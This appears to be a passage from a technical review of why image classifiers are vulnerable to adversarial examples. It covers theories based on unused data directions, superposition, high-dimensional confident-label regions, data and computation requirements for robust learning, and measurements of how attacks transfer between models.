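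In these settings the harmful direction depends on the data, not on the network's random starting weights. Two networks trained separately on the same data should therefore share it, which may explain why attacks transfer between them. But photographs are far from perpendicular to one another, since most share broad areas of similar brightness. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images in only 3,072 dimensions, too many to be nearly perpendicular. The theorems prove that training alone can cause fragility, but not that it does so for photographs.

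### Directions the data never use

Photographs lie close to a low-dimensional surface in the space of possible images. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023), by Melamed and colleagues, studies the simplest case, where all the data lie in a flat subspace of d dimensions.

Each training step changes a first-layer unit's weights by a combination of the training inputs, so the change stays inside the subspace those inputs span. The part of the weights perpendicular to that subspace keeps its random starting value. It doesn't affect the network's output on the training data or on test data of the same kind, so measuring ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal it. An attacker can still use it by moving an input out of the subspace.

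Melamed and colleagues train only the first layer of a two-layer network, starting from random weights with variance 1/n, and fix each of the m output weights at ±1/√m. If half of the units are active, the slope of the output in the n − d directions the data do not use is about √((n − d)/2n). With n = 3,072 and d = 100, that is about 0.7. An input with a score of 1 then needs a perturbation of length about 1.4 to bring its score to zero, while the input typically has a length of 55. They prove that small ℓ2 perturbations in these directions flip the label, and that the size needed depends on the score and hardly on n as long as d is much smaller than n.

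Starting from smaller weights reduces the leftover slope. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, gradually removes the leftover part of the weights because nothing in the data restores it. Melamed and colleagues prove that both changes make the network more robust to perturbations in the unused directions.

This mechanism should produce little transfer. The leftover weights come from the random starting point, so two networks with different starting points have unrelated slopes outside the subspace. Nakkiran's perturbations likewise hardly ever transferred. Unused directions also cannot account for all adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues point out that Stutz and co-workers found adversarial examples on the surface of natural images as well as off it.

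### More features than dimensions

A layer of a network represents an input as a list of activations, one for each unit. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often treat a concept, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of activations, and call these directions features. A layer with d units has only d perpendicular directions, but it can store many more features if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition.

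The cost is interference. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j.

On ordinary inputs most features are inactive, so overlapping features add little to a target feature. But an attacker can raise many unrelated features slightly at once. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the target.

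In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition causes fragility. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features are rarely active, they rarely interfere with each other, so the network stores more of them. Gorton and Lewis varied how often features were active, from every input to one in ten, to obtain 30 networks with different amounts of superposition. They then perturbed the inputs by up to 10% of the average input length. Networks with more features per dimension were generally damaged more, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

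Adversarial training also reduced superposition in these networks. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. But many adversarially trained networks were more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as the amount.

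Gorton and Lewis have weaker evidence from full-sized networks, because no one knows how to change superposition there directly. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features in a large dictionary. The autoencoders did better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, than on the ordinary version. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and write that they have no other explanation. However, adversarial training may make activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap.

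They also found that a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage of ResNet-18 from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack left it almost unchanged at 128. This fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features. The increase could also be a side effect, if autoencoders need more features to describe any unusual activations.

Stevinson and colleagues used an artificial task in which they could recompute the true label after any perturbation. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass this information through a narrow layer. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps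 between the classes' representations in that layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be perfect agreement).

They also tested why attacks transfer. If two networks' feature arrangements differ only by a rotation, the most effective perturbation is the same for both. Correlations in the data restrict the possible arrangements, because features that are often active together must be arranged so that they don't interfere. With uncorrelated inputs, separately trained networks arranged their features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred, and when a single pattern of correlations linked all the classes, 98% did. In this account, as in Frei's and Vardi's theorems, the data determine which weaknesses networks share.

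The results for photographs are harder to interpret. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, another common kind of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. They measured how strongly each attack pushed the scores of classes other than the original and the target, and compared this with the push predicted from the overlaps between class directions. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer but 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one.

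Simple geometry accounts for part of this fall. If the class directions were evenly spread, even a random shift towards the target class would have an average correlation with the predicted direction of about 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.26 in ten. More importantly, ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have far more than ten dimensions before the output, and they are still vulnerable. When Stevinson and colleagues removed the narrow layer and used light weight decay, the correlation was only 0.14. With strong weight decay, the activations varied in only six main directions and the correlation rose to 0.79. Overlap between class directions therefore seems to explain little of the fragility of a lightly regularised CIFAR-10 network. Superposition in earlier layers could still matter. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

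### The range of inputs that a network labels with confidence

Ordinary networks also give confident labels to images that don't look like anything. In 2014, Goodfellow and his co-authors fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on MNIST. For 98% of them, the network assigned some digit a probability above 50%. Salvatore and colleagues base an explanation on this behaviour. For each class, they consider the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9.

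To sample the set, they begin with an image in which every pixel value is uniformly random. As in projected gradient descent, they then change the pixels step by step, here to raise the class's log-probability, and clip values to the range from 0 to 1. They stop once the probability passes 0.9. From many such samples they calculate the participation ratio,

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where the λⱼ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

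| CIFAR-10 inputs | Participation ratio (maximum 3,072) |
|---|---|
| Images that a standard network confidently assigns to a class | about 3,060 |
| The same for a network with 43% robust accuracy | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class |
| The same for the most robust networks | about 250 on average |
| Natural images of a class | about 10 |

A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 dimensions for natural images and at least 500 for the standard network's sets. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the set for "cat" fills so much of the space that every image of a dog or a truck lies close to it.

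They illustrate this with a model in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. In each direction, the squared difference between the point and the centre averages 1/6. The D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width contribute this in full, while the others contribute only the distance beyond its edge. With D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

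Dimension is only part of the reason, because these ellipsoids are also very large compared with the cube, whose half-diagonal is 27.7. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with all radii equal to 1 would have a squared distance of about 468 from a random point, hardly less than a low-dimensional one. Even the large ellipsoid is typically about 7 from a random point, fourteen times the standard ℓ2 budget, so the model does not produce small adversarial perturbations.

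The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to just over 70%. The more robust networks had lower participation ratios, and the search had to move farther from the starting noise to reach a confident label. The squared distance was close to zero for the least robust networks and about 600 for the sets with the lowest dimension. Starting from natural images of other classes gave slightly shorter distances but nearly the same ranking. In the most robust networks, a few of the lowest-dimensional classes produced samples that people could recognise as a horse, dog or deer.

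This correlation does not establish that high dimension causes fragility. The sampling starts from uniform noise, which has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a tiny change produces a confident label, the samples are still almost pure noise and the ratio stays near its maximum. The ratio falls when the search has to make large changes, because the class's own pattern begins to dominate. The participation ratio and the distance therefore both largely measure how much change is needed to obtain a chosen label. Robust accuracy measures something similar around natural images.

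Strictly speaking, the set has all 3,072 dimensions for every network. The output varies continuously with the pixels, so if an image has a probability above 0.9, so do all the images in a small ball around it. This is also true of robust networks, although their samples spread less evenly.

The 0.9 threshold also complicates the comparison, because it is harder for robust networks to reach than for standard ones. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident, but robust networks usually give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, so a typical natural image lies outside their sets. Some of the extra distance may reflect this lower confidence in general. The problem is more obvious for CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity score of 0.6, although a real photograph of a cat scores about 0.3 against a simple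 caption. The sets had about the same dimension for a meaningful caption as for a string of random letters.

The natural images are also not a like-for-like comparison, because they come from a camera, while the network's samples come from a search through all possible images. The matching set for people would contain everything they confidently call a cat, including drawings, oddly coloured cats and cats behind heavy static. If we laid the full variation of one CIFAR-10 class over uniform noise, the participation ratio would be about 50, ignoring clipping. With a tenth of the class variance, it would be about 1,200. The ratio for people therefore depends on how faint a cat they can recognise in static, which the experiment did not measure. However, people do not confidently see a cat in almost pure noise, so they do differ from standard networks.

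Testing for a cause would require changing the dimension directly and checking whether robust accuracy changes too. The 18 networks were not trained for that purpose, and most became robust through adversarial training, which could have lowered the dimension as a side effect. An earlier experiment by Goodfellow and his co-authors came closer to a direct intervention. They trained a network until it gave no confident label to any of their random noise images, but a single gradient step from the noise still produced an image that it labeled confidently.

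## The view that robust classifiers exist but are costly to learn

In the settings that Vardi, Frei and their colleagues studied, a robust network exists, but ordinary training does not find it. Another method might, but it could need more examples, more computing time or a larger network than is feasible. Researchers have proved theorems about all three requirements.

Bubeck and colleagues include the first two in a list of four mutually exclusive explanations for why every known classification method is vulnerable:

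1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Identifying a robust classifier takes too much training data.
3. A limited amount of data is enough to identify one, but the computation is intractable.
4. Researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

They count the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues as support for the first explanation and regard all research on defences as an investigation of the fourth. Their own results support the third explanation and are evidence against the second.

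### One example or many

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved the main theorem behind the second explanation in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. An image in their model is a list of n values. Images in class +1 are a fixed pattern θ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and images in class −1 are −θ plus the same kind of noise. The values in θ are typically of size 1, while σ grows as the fourth root of n. One training example is then enough for 99% ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of a fixed size ε requires a number of examples proportional to ε²√n.

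Their learning rule multiplies each of the m training examples by its label and averages the results to get a list of weights w. The classifier then labels an input x by the sign of w·x.

1. Each weight equals the matching value of θ plus noise of size σ/√m.
2. For a new image of class +1, the pattern contributes about n to the score. The noise in the weights and the noise in the image are independent, so their products mostly cancel and leave an error of about σ²√n/√m. Since σ² is proportional to √n, that error is a fixed multiple of n/√m. If the multiple is small, one example is enough.
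3. An attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Nothing cancels in this sum. When noise dominates the weights, it is about 0.8nσ/√m.
4. The score therefore stays positive only if m is greater than about 0.64ε²σ², which grows as ε²√n.

Suppose n = 3,072, every value of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 4.83, which is the noise level at which one example gives 99% ordinary accuracy. The averaging rule then has roughly these accuracies:

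| Training examples | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99% | 59% |
| 14 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

The gap is modest at this size because √3,072 is only 55. It widens for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. If we again set the noise so that one example gives 99% ordinary accuracy, an attack with ε = 0.25 reduces accuracy to almost zero, and restoring it to 50% takes about seven examples.

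Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound that holds for every learning rule, not just averaging. They draw θ at random and consider the best possible estimate of it from the m examples. If no value in that estimate exceeds ε in magnitude, an attacker can subtract the estimate from every image of class +1 and add it to every image of class −1. Given the training data, the two altered classes then follow the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than chance. The same perturbation works against every classifier trained on those examples, so in this model attacks transfer even between classifiers that have nothing else in common.

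The lower bound is informative only in very high dimensions. In the example with 3,072 values and one training image, the estimate's values are typically 0.2 in size, but the largest is about 0.75, so the argument gives no limit at ε = 0.25 or 0.5.

### When the data gap disappears

The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of noise. In a second model, every value is either 1 or −1 and matches the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to 1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1 and needs only one example for 99% robust accuracy.

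MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so they resemble this second model. When Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to their MNIST networks, the networks needed far fewer examples to become robust. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did. That fits the Gaussian model, although a different training method might need fewer examples for robustness.

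Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons why the lower bound might not apply to real photographs. The noise may be smaller relative to the pattern, or the learner may start with useful prior information. The proof assumes a learner with no prior information about the pattern, whereas a convolutional network is already built to process an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the image. They suggest that building more such information into networks could make robust learning easier.

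### Worst-case guarantees

Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that, in the worst case over all distributions, robust learning needs about as many examples as ordinary learning. That number is proportional to the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Under the best earlier guarantee for robust learning, the number of examples could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

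Montasser (2026) had proved the same result a month earlier with a different method in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, but that proof gives the optimal rate only for families that contain a perfectly robust classifier.

Such a guarantee can be loose, as Schmidt's model shows. Linear classifiers on 3,072 values have a VC dimension of 3,072, so guaranteeing an error of 1% takes about 300,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. In Schmidt's model, one example is enough for ordinary learning and a handful for robust learning. The worst-case bound is too large to reveal the difference between them. It is even less informative for modern networks, because their VC dimension is typically in the millions and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

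The proofs may matter more for training methods. Adversarial training picks the single classifier in a family that makes the fewest errors on attacked training images. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that this can fail however much data is available, even for a family with a VC dimension of 1. Both 2026 methods avoid the problem by training many classifiers on random parts of the data and taking a majority vote. Each classifier may have some perturbation that fools it, but these perturbations tend to differ between classifiers, so any given one usually fools only a minority of the classifiers.

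Voting reduces the number of examples needed but requires more computation. Montasser proved that for some families with VC dimension v, a method that can only call such a training routine must run it at least 2^(v+1) − 1 times, regardless of the number of examples, which is about two million runs for v = 20. For linear classifiers, the number of runs his method needs grows only in proportion to v.

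### Unlabelled and generated images

In the Gaussian model, the extra examples do not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained a first classifier on just enough labelled examples for ordinary learning, used it to label a larger unlabelled set, and averaged that set. If the first classifier is right two-thirds of the time, the correct and incorrect labels partly cancel, but the average still points along θ, at a third of its length. Only the direction matters to the final classifier, and the noise shrinks with more examples. They proved that this method needs only a constant factor more examples in total than fully labelled learning. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proves a similar result.

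Irrelevant images make this method much less efficient. If only a tenth of the unlabelled images belong to either class, the method needs ten times as many relevant images as it would if they all did, and therefore a hundred times as many images in total.

The idea also worked on photographs. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and reached 62.5% accuracy under their strongest attack at the usual ℓ∞ budget, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method that used only CIFAR-10. Training on the same extra images without a defence against attacks gave 0%. On SVHN, they removed the labels from 531,000 extra images and still gained 4 to 10 percentage points over training on the labelled set alone. Restoring the true labels added at most one point.

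Researchers have since replaced the extra photographs with generated ones. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) use sets of 1 million to 50 million synthetic images for CIFAR-10, generated by a diffusion model trained only on the original training set. They describe this approach as arguably the most effective remedy so far for robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls while the training loss keeps improving.

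The success of generated images complicates the claim that CIFAR-10 is too small. Schmidt's lower bound applies to any procedure that starts from the same examples, including one that trains a generator and then learns from its output. Generated images can only contain information about the classes that came from the original photographs or the generator's design. Since these images help substantially, earlier training methods must have left some of that information unused.

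### A task that is hard to compute

Bubeck and colleagues argue that data is probably not the main obstacle. Suppose a learner knows that one of N candidate classifiers is robust. It can test every candidate on the training examples under every permitted perturbation and keep the best. The number of examples needed is proportional to the logarithm of N, so even 2^3,072 candidates require only a few thousand examples times a factor for the desired accuracy. But testing that many candidates is computationally infeasible.

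They extend the argument to classes that a neural network could generate. The number of examples the guarantee requires then grows roughly in proportion to the generator's number of weights times its number of layers. For a generator with 50 million weights, the guarantee would require more than 50 million examples, a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. That is far fewer than an exponential number, but the datasets researchers use may still be too small.

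To show that computation alone can be the obstacle, they built a task around two distributions that are hard to tell apart by averages. In a small version of the task, a value in class A is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A value in class B is 0 two-thirds of the time, √3 one-sixth of the time, and −√3 one-sixth of the time. Both distributions have the same mean, variance and average cube as a standard normal variable, yet every possible value in A is at least 0.73 away from every possible value in B.

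1. Choose 100 hidden directions at random in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Along each one, inputs of class A follow the first distribution and inputs of class B the second. In all other directions, both classes follow the same normal distribution.
2. Any two inputs from different classes are then at least 7.3 apart, so someone who knows the hidden directions can classify robustly against ℓ2 perturbations of up to about 3.6.
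3. A learner that does not know them has to search. Averages of single values, and of products of two or three values, are the same for both classes. The first difference appears in products of four, of which there are about 3.7 trillion.
4. Finally, add one more value, which is 0 in class A and a small number ρ in class B. Ordinary learning is now trivial, but an attacker with a budget of ρ can erase the difference.

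The full construction matches more and more moments (averages of powers) as the dimension grows, and blurs the values slightly. Bubeck and colleagues need both changes to prove that robust learning takes exponentially many queries. Each query returns the average of some function over the data, with a small error. Gradient descent and most other standard methods can work entirely from such averages. Nearest-neighbour methods cannot, but Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for them too. More data would not remove the difficulty for query-based methods, because the theorem holds even when the answers are more precise than any feasible dataset could provide.

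Natural images probably do not look like the data in this construction. In the full construction, gradient methods cannot achieve robust accuracy even slightly better than chance. On CIFAR-10, however, adversarial training, which is a gradient method, finds networks that do far better than chance under attack. Computational hardness could still explain why these networks do worse than people, but nobody has proved such hardness for a realistic distribution of images. Bubeck and colleagues call this the most important open question for their thesis.

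### The number of parameters

A robust classifier may also need a larger network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider any family of functions with p adjustable parameters of reasonable size. The training set has m examples with n values each, scaled so that a typical input has a length of about 1. If a function fits the training labels more closely than the noise in those labels should allow, its output must somewhere change at a rate of at least about

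√(mn/p)

per unit of distance, ignoring constants and logarithms. A function that fits the data with a slope near 1 therefore needs about m·n parameters, although m parameters are generally enough just to fit the labels.

The proof starts with one fixed function whose slope never exceeds L, and with labels that are random coin tosses.

1. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, which here means that any function with a limited slope is close to its average on nearly all inputs. The fixed function can therefore come near +1 or near −1 on a sizeable share of inputs, but not both. The rarer of the two has a probability of at most about exp(−n/L²).
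2. Both labels occur often, so the probability that the function fits all m examples is at most about exp(−mn/L²).
3. A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) functions that differ noticeably. If p is much smaller than mn/L², probably none of them fits.

Label noise is essential because, if the labels followed a simple smooth rule, a small family of functions could contain that rule and fit any number of examples. Noise makes part of each label unpredictable, so the network has to memorise that part. Having m·n parameters is also nearly sufficient, because a function that stores every training example and puts a smooth bump around each one takes m(n + 1) parameters.

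For MNIST, m·n is 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke argue that the relevant dimension is lower, because digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. With 15 to 150 effective dimensions, the estimate falls to between 1 and 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with at most about a billion in the robustly trained networks of 2021. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative.

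The count is easier to meet for CIFAR-10. Even with all 3,072 dimensions, m·n is about 154 million, so a network with 36 million parameters, a common size in this research, would need a slope of only about 2. With 100 effective dimensions, m·n falls to 5 million, which such a network easily exceeds. The law therefore explains little about why networks of this size remain fragile on CIFAR-10.

A function can also be steep without making typical images vulnerable. The law concerns only the steepest point, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small, so the steep places could be confined to rare inputs.

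Isoperimetry is the same kind of assumption that the inevitability theorems make about images, but it is easier to satisfy here. The data may consist of many separate clusters, as long as each cluster is isoperimetric and there are far fewer clusters than examples. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption and finds that about m parameters may then be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarises the corresponding lower bound on the slope as being of order m^(1/n). For CIFAR-10, m^(1/n) is 1.004, so the bound barely restricts the slope.

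Extra training images reduce the shortage of data, but they increase the number of parameters a network needs to fit noisy labels smoothly. Fifty million generated images are a thousand times as many as CIFAR-10's training set contains, so fitting them this way would take about a thousand times as many parameters. A network that doesn't fit the noise can avoid this requirement. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments by Rice and colleagues in which early stopping improved robustness.

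## Transfer between models and what it shows about the cause

The explanations so far differ on whether separately trained networks should share weaknesses. A perturbation computed on one network would often fool another if fragility came from patterns in the data, but rarely if it came from random starting weights. Measuring transfer can therefore help distinguish the explanations, as long as we account for perturbation size, because transfer rates rise steeply with it.

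### Transfer between digit classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the second. For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbations that fooled it on the test digits, then tested the altered digits on the other two networks. They repeated the test with longer perturbations in the same directions. The table gives perturbation size as the root mean square (RMS) change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For these digits, an RMS change of 0.1 is an ℓ2 distance of 2.8.

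| Source | Target | Target's error, RMS about 0.06 | Target's error, RMS 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (same half) | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A (same half) | 6.3% | 96% |
| A | C (other half) | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C (other half) | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A (other half) | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B (other half) | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | Any | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

All three networks mislabelled about 2% of the unaltered digits, and the smallest perturbations barely raised that rate when transferred between networks trained on different data. Larger perturbations transferred almost completely between networks trained on the same half of the data, and 22% to 50% of the time between networks trained on different halves.

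These results count against Szegedy and colleagues' own suggestion that adversarial examples might lie in extremely improbable pockets close to every input, as rational numbers are close to every real number. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that transfer would then be surprising. If the pockets of two networks were unrelated, an adversarial example for one would fool the other no more often than random noise does, which is less than 3% of the time here.

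In another experiment, Szegedy and colleagues compared six models trained on the same digits. Perturbations computed on one network with two hidden layers gave a second such network an error of 20.3%, and perturbations computed on the second gave the first an error of 6.6%. Noise caused no errors in either. One heavily regularised linear classifier got 21% to 25% of the digits wrong when the perturbations came from four of the other models, but this is not evidence of transfer, because the classifier already got 21.2% of the unaltered training digits wrong.

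Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the comparison to other learning methods. They first trained five models with each method, on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Attacks between logistic regression models, which are linear classifiers, succeeded more than 94% of the time, and attacks between neural networks at least 49% of the time. However, the attacks could change each pixel by 0.3, which allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 8.4, five times the typical length of Szegedy's smallest perturbations.

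They then trained one model per method on all 50,000 training digits and attacked across methods, with a budget of 0.25 per pixel for the neural network and logistic regression. Perturbations computed on logistic regression fooled a support vector machine, also a linear classifier here, 91.4% of the time and a decision tree 87.4% of the time. A decision tree classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests and has no gradient, so transferred perturbations can fool a model that gradient methods could not attack directly. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates from 0.8% to 38.3% depending on which model the perturbations were computed on. Rates for perturbations computed on the decision tree are not comparable, because these were only about a tenth as large as the others.

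Papernot and colleagues also fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon 96.2% of the time and by Google 88.9% of the time. For each attack, they first sent the service 800 queries and trained a logistic regression surrogate on its answers. As Goodfellow points out, a surrogate trained to copy a target learns its boundary more accurately, which raises the transfer rate. These attacks matter for security, but they reveal less about why independently trained models share weaknesses.

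### Transfer between photograph classifiers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ran the first extensive transfer tests on large ImageNet networks. They tested three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label that the attacker chose in advance. They also attacked four networks at once and tested the result on the fifth.

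| Attack | RMS change, out of 255 | Success against a network not used as a source |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, one source | about 23 | 61% to 95% |
| Untargeted, four sources | about 17 | 94% to 100% |
| Targeted, one source | about 23 | 0% to 4% |
| Targeted, four sources | about 30 | 11% to 46% |

A targeted attack built on one network almost never made another network predict the target label, although it always worked on the network it was built on. Building the attack on four networks together helped a great deal, probably because it could no longer rely on a quirk of one network. Similar architecture mattered less than one might expect, since perturbations from VGG-16 fooled the 50-layer ResNet slightly more often than those from the deeper ResNets did.

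These perturbations were again large. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, an RMS change of 23 out of 255 is an ℓ2 distance of about 35, compared with the budget of 10 that Shafahi and colleagues used for their larger photographs. Liu and colleagues found that perturbations with an RMS change below 2 still fooled the source model but did not transfer well.

They also submitted targeted examples to Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier whose training data and architecture they did not know. By their own subjective count, Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the photograph for 57% of the examples made from VGG-16 alone and 76% of those made from four models. The labels were close to the chosen target for 2% of the VGG-16 examples and 18% of the four-model examples. For instance, Clarifai labelled a photograph of a viaduct "window" after it had been altered to target "window screen".

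Around the same time, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that each fool a network on many different images. Liu and colleagues report that images altered this way also transferred between ImageNet networks. A universal perturbation cannot depend on the fine details of one image, so the networks it fools must be sensitive to the same pattern across many inputs.

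In binary classification, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because there is only one wrong label. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that binary classification is the usual case in computer security, where a file is either malicious or harmless.

### Recent measurements

Newer experiments confirm that untargeted attacks transfer at large budgets. Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, attacked a GoogLeNet trained on CIFAR-10. Multi-step perturbations fooled it 93% of the time when they came from a ResNet-50 and 91% when they came from a DenseNet-161. Combining the two sources raised the rate to 96%. Attacks from a small network trained to imitate both reached 95% and took about a sixth of the time to compute. But the RMS change was about 25 out of 255, or 5.4 in ℓ2, more than ten times the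 standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. GoogLeNet is also a 2014 design, so the result is weak evidence about the most capable vision models now in use.

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested targets that do not learn their own features. They described each CIFAR-10 image by its histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which records how strongly brightness changes in each of several directions within small patches. They trained simple classifiers on these descriptions and attacked them with perturbations from a VGG-16 network. At a budget of 4/255, with the best HOG settings, a one-step attack reduced accuracy from 86.2% to 59.8% for a support vector machine and from 71.6% to 59.7% for a nearest-neighbour classifier. For comparison, AlexNet, an ordinary convolutional network, fell from 90% to about 77%.

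Hsain and colleagues go too far in concluding that vulnerability is "a fundamental property of image classification systems." They used only one source network, and they appear to have measured accuracy on images the classifiers had trained on. They also report an average cosine similarity of about 0.83 between original and attacked images at 8/255. A change that small should leave the similarity above 0.99 for an ordinary photograph, so either the perturbations were larger than stated or the similarity was calculated on something other than the raw images.

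Hsain and colleagues tested only clean images and the two kinds of attack, so we cannot tell how much random noise of the same size would have reduced accuracy. A one-step attack shifts nearly every pixel by the full budget and creates small false edges in smooth areas, which might disrupt an edge-based method such as HOG whatever their pattern. That could also explain why the one-step attack reduced accuracy more than the multi-step attack in every comparison. They suggest instead that multi-step attacks exploit details of the source network that HOG discards. Testing random noise of matched size would help to decide between these explanations.

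Mahmood and co-workers found that attacks transferred strongly within a family of architectures but only weakly between convolutional networks and vision transformers. A difference in architecture can therefore reduce transfer even when both models learn their own features. Researchers have also found altered text inputs that transfer between language models, though text has no direct equivalent of a small change to every pixel.

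### When a step along one gradient raises another model's loss

A simple calculation shows why transfer depends so much on size. Let g_s be the gradient of the source's loss with respect to the pixels, and g_t the gradient of the target's loss at the same image. The attacker takes a step of length ε along the source's gradient:

δ = ε·g_s/‖g_s‖.

If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by g_t·δ, which equals

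ε·‖g_t‖·cos(g_s, g_t).

A direct attack of length ε would raise the target's loss by ε·‖g_t‖, where g_t is the gradient of the target's loss. A transferred attack of the same length raises it by that amount times the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, so it must be longer by a factor of one over the cosine to have the same effect.

In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.018 in size, with either sign equally likely. A cosine of 0.2 is eleven times as large, so it indicates strong alignment. Suppose a direct attack on a CIFAR-10 network needs an ℓ2 distance of 0.1. An attack transferred from another network would need a distance of 0.5, the standard budget, if the cosine between the two networks' gradients were 0.2, and about 5.5 if it were 0.018. Two networks can therefore share adversarial examples within an ordinary budget even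 when their gradients are about 78 degrees apart.

The ℓ∞ version has a similar form. The effect of a one-step attack depends on how much of the target's gradient, measured by absolute size, has the same sign as the source's. If the signs agree on 60% of it and disagree on the other 40%, the attack has a fifth of the effect of a direct one.

Liu and colleagues found that most of their untargeted attacks on ImageNet transferred between networks, even though the networks' gradients had cosines close to zero, which they described as almost orthogonal. In the 150,528 dimensions of a 224 × 224 photograph, a random cosine is typically only 0.0026, so even 0.05 would be far above chance. An attack with that cosine would need to be 20 times as long as a direct one to have the same effect. This is broadly in line with their finding that tiny perturbations fooled the source network, but reliable transfer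 needed much larger ones.

However, the linear approximation is unlikely to hold over such long steps. Liu and colleagues mapped how each of five networks labelled images on a plane through one photograph of an anemone fish. One axis of the plane was VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random direction. The regions with the correct label lined up well across the networks, and all were narrower along the gradient, on both sides of the photograph. If the linear approximation held, moving against the gradient would make the correct label more certain, but it led out of the region much sooner than moving in the random direction did. On this photograph, the networks were evidently sensitive to the gradient pattern whether it was added or subtracted.

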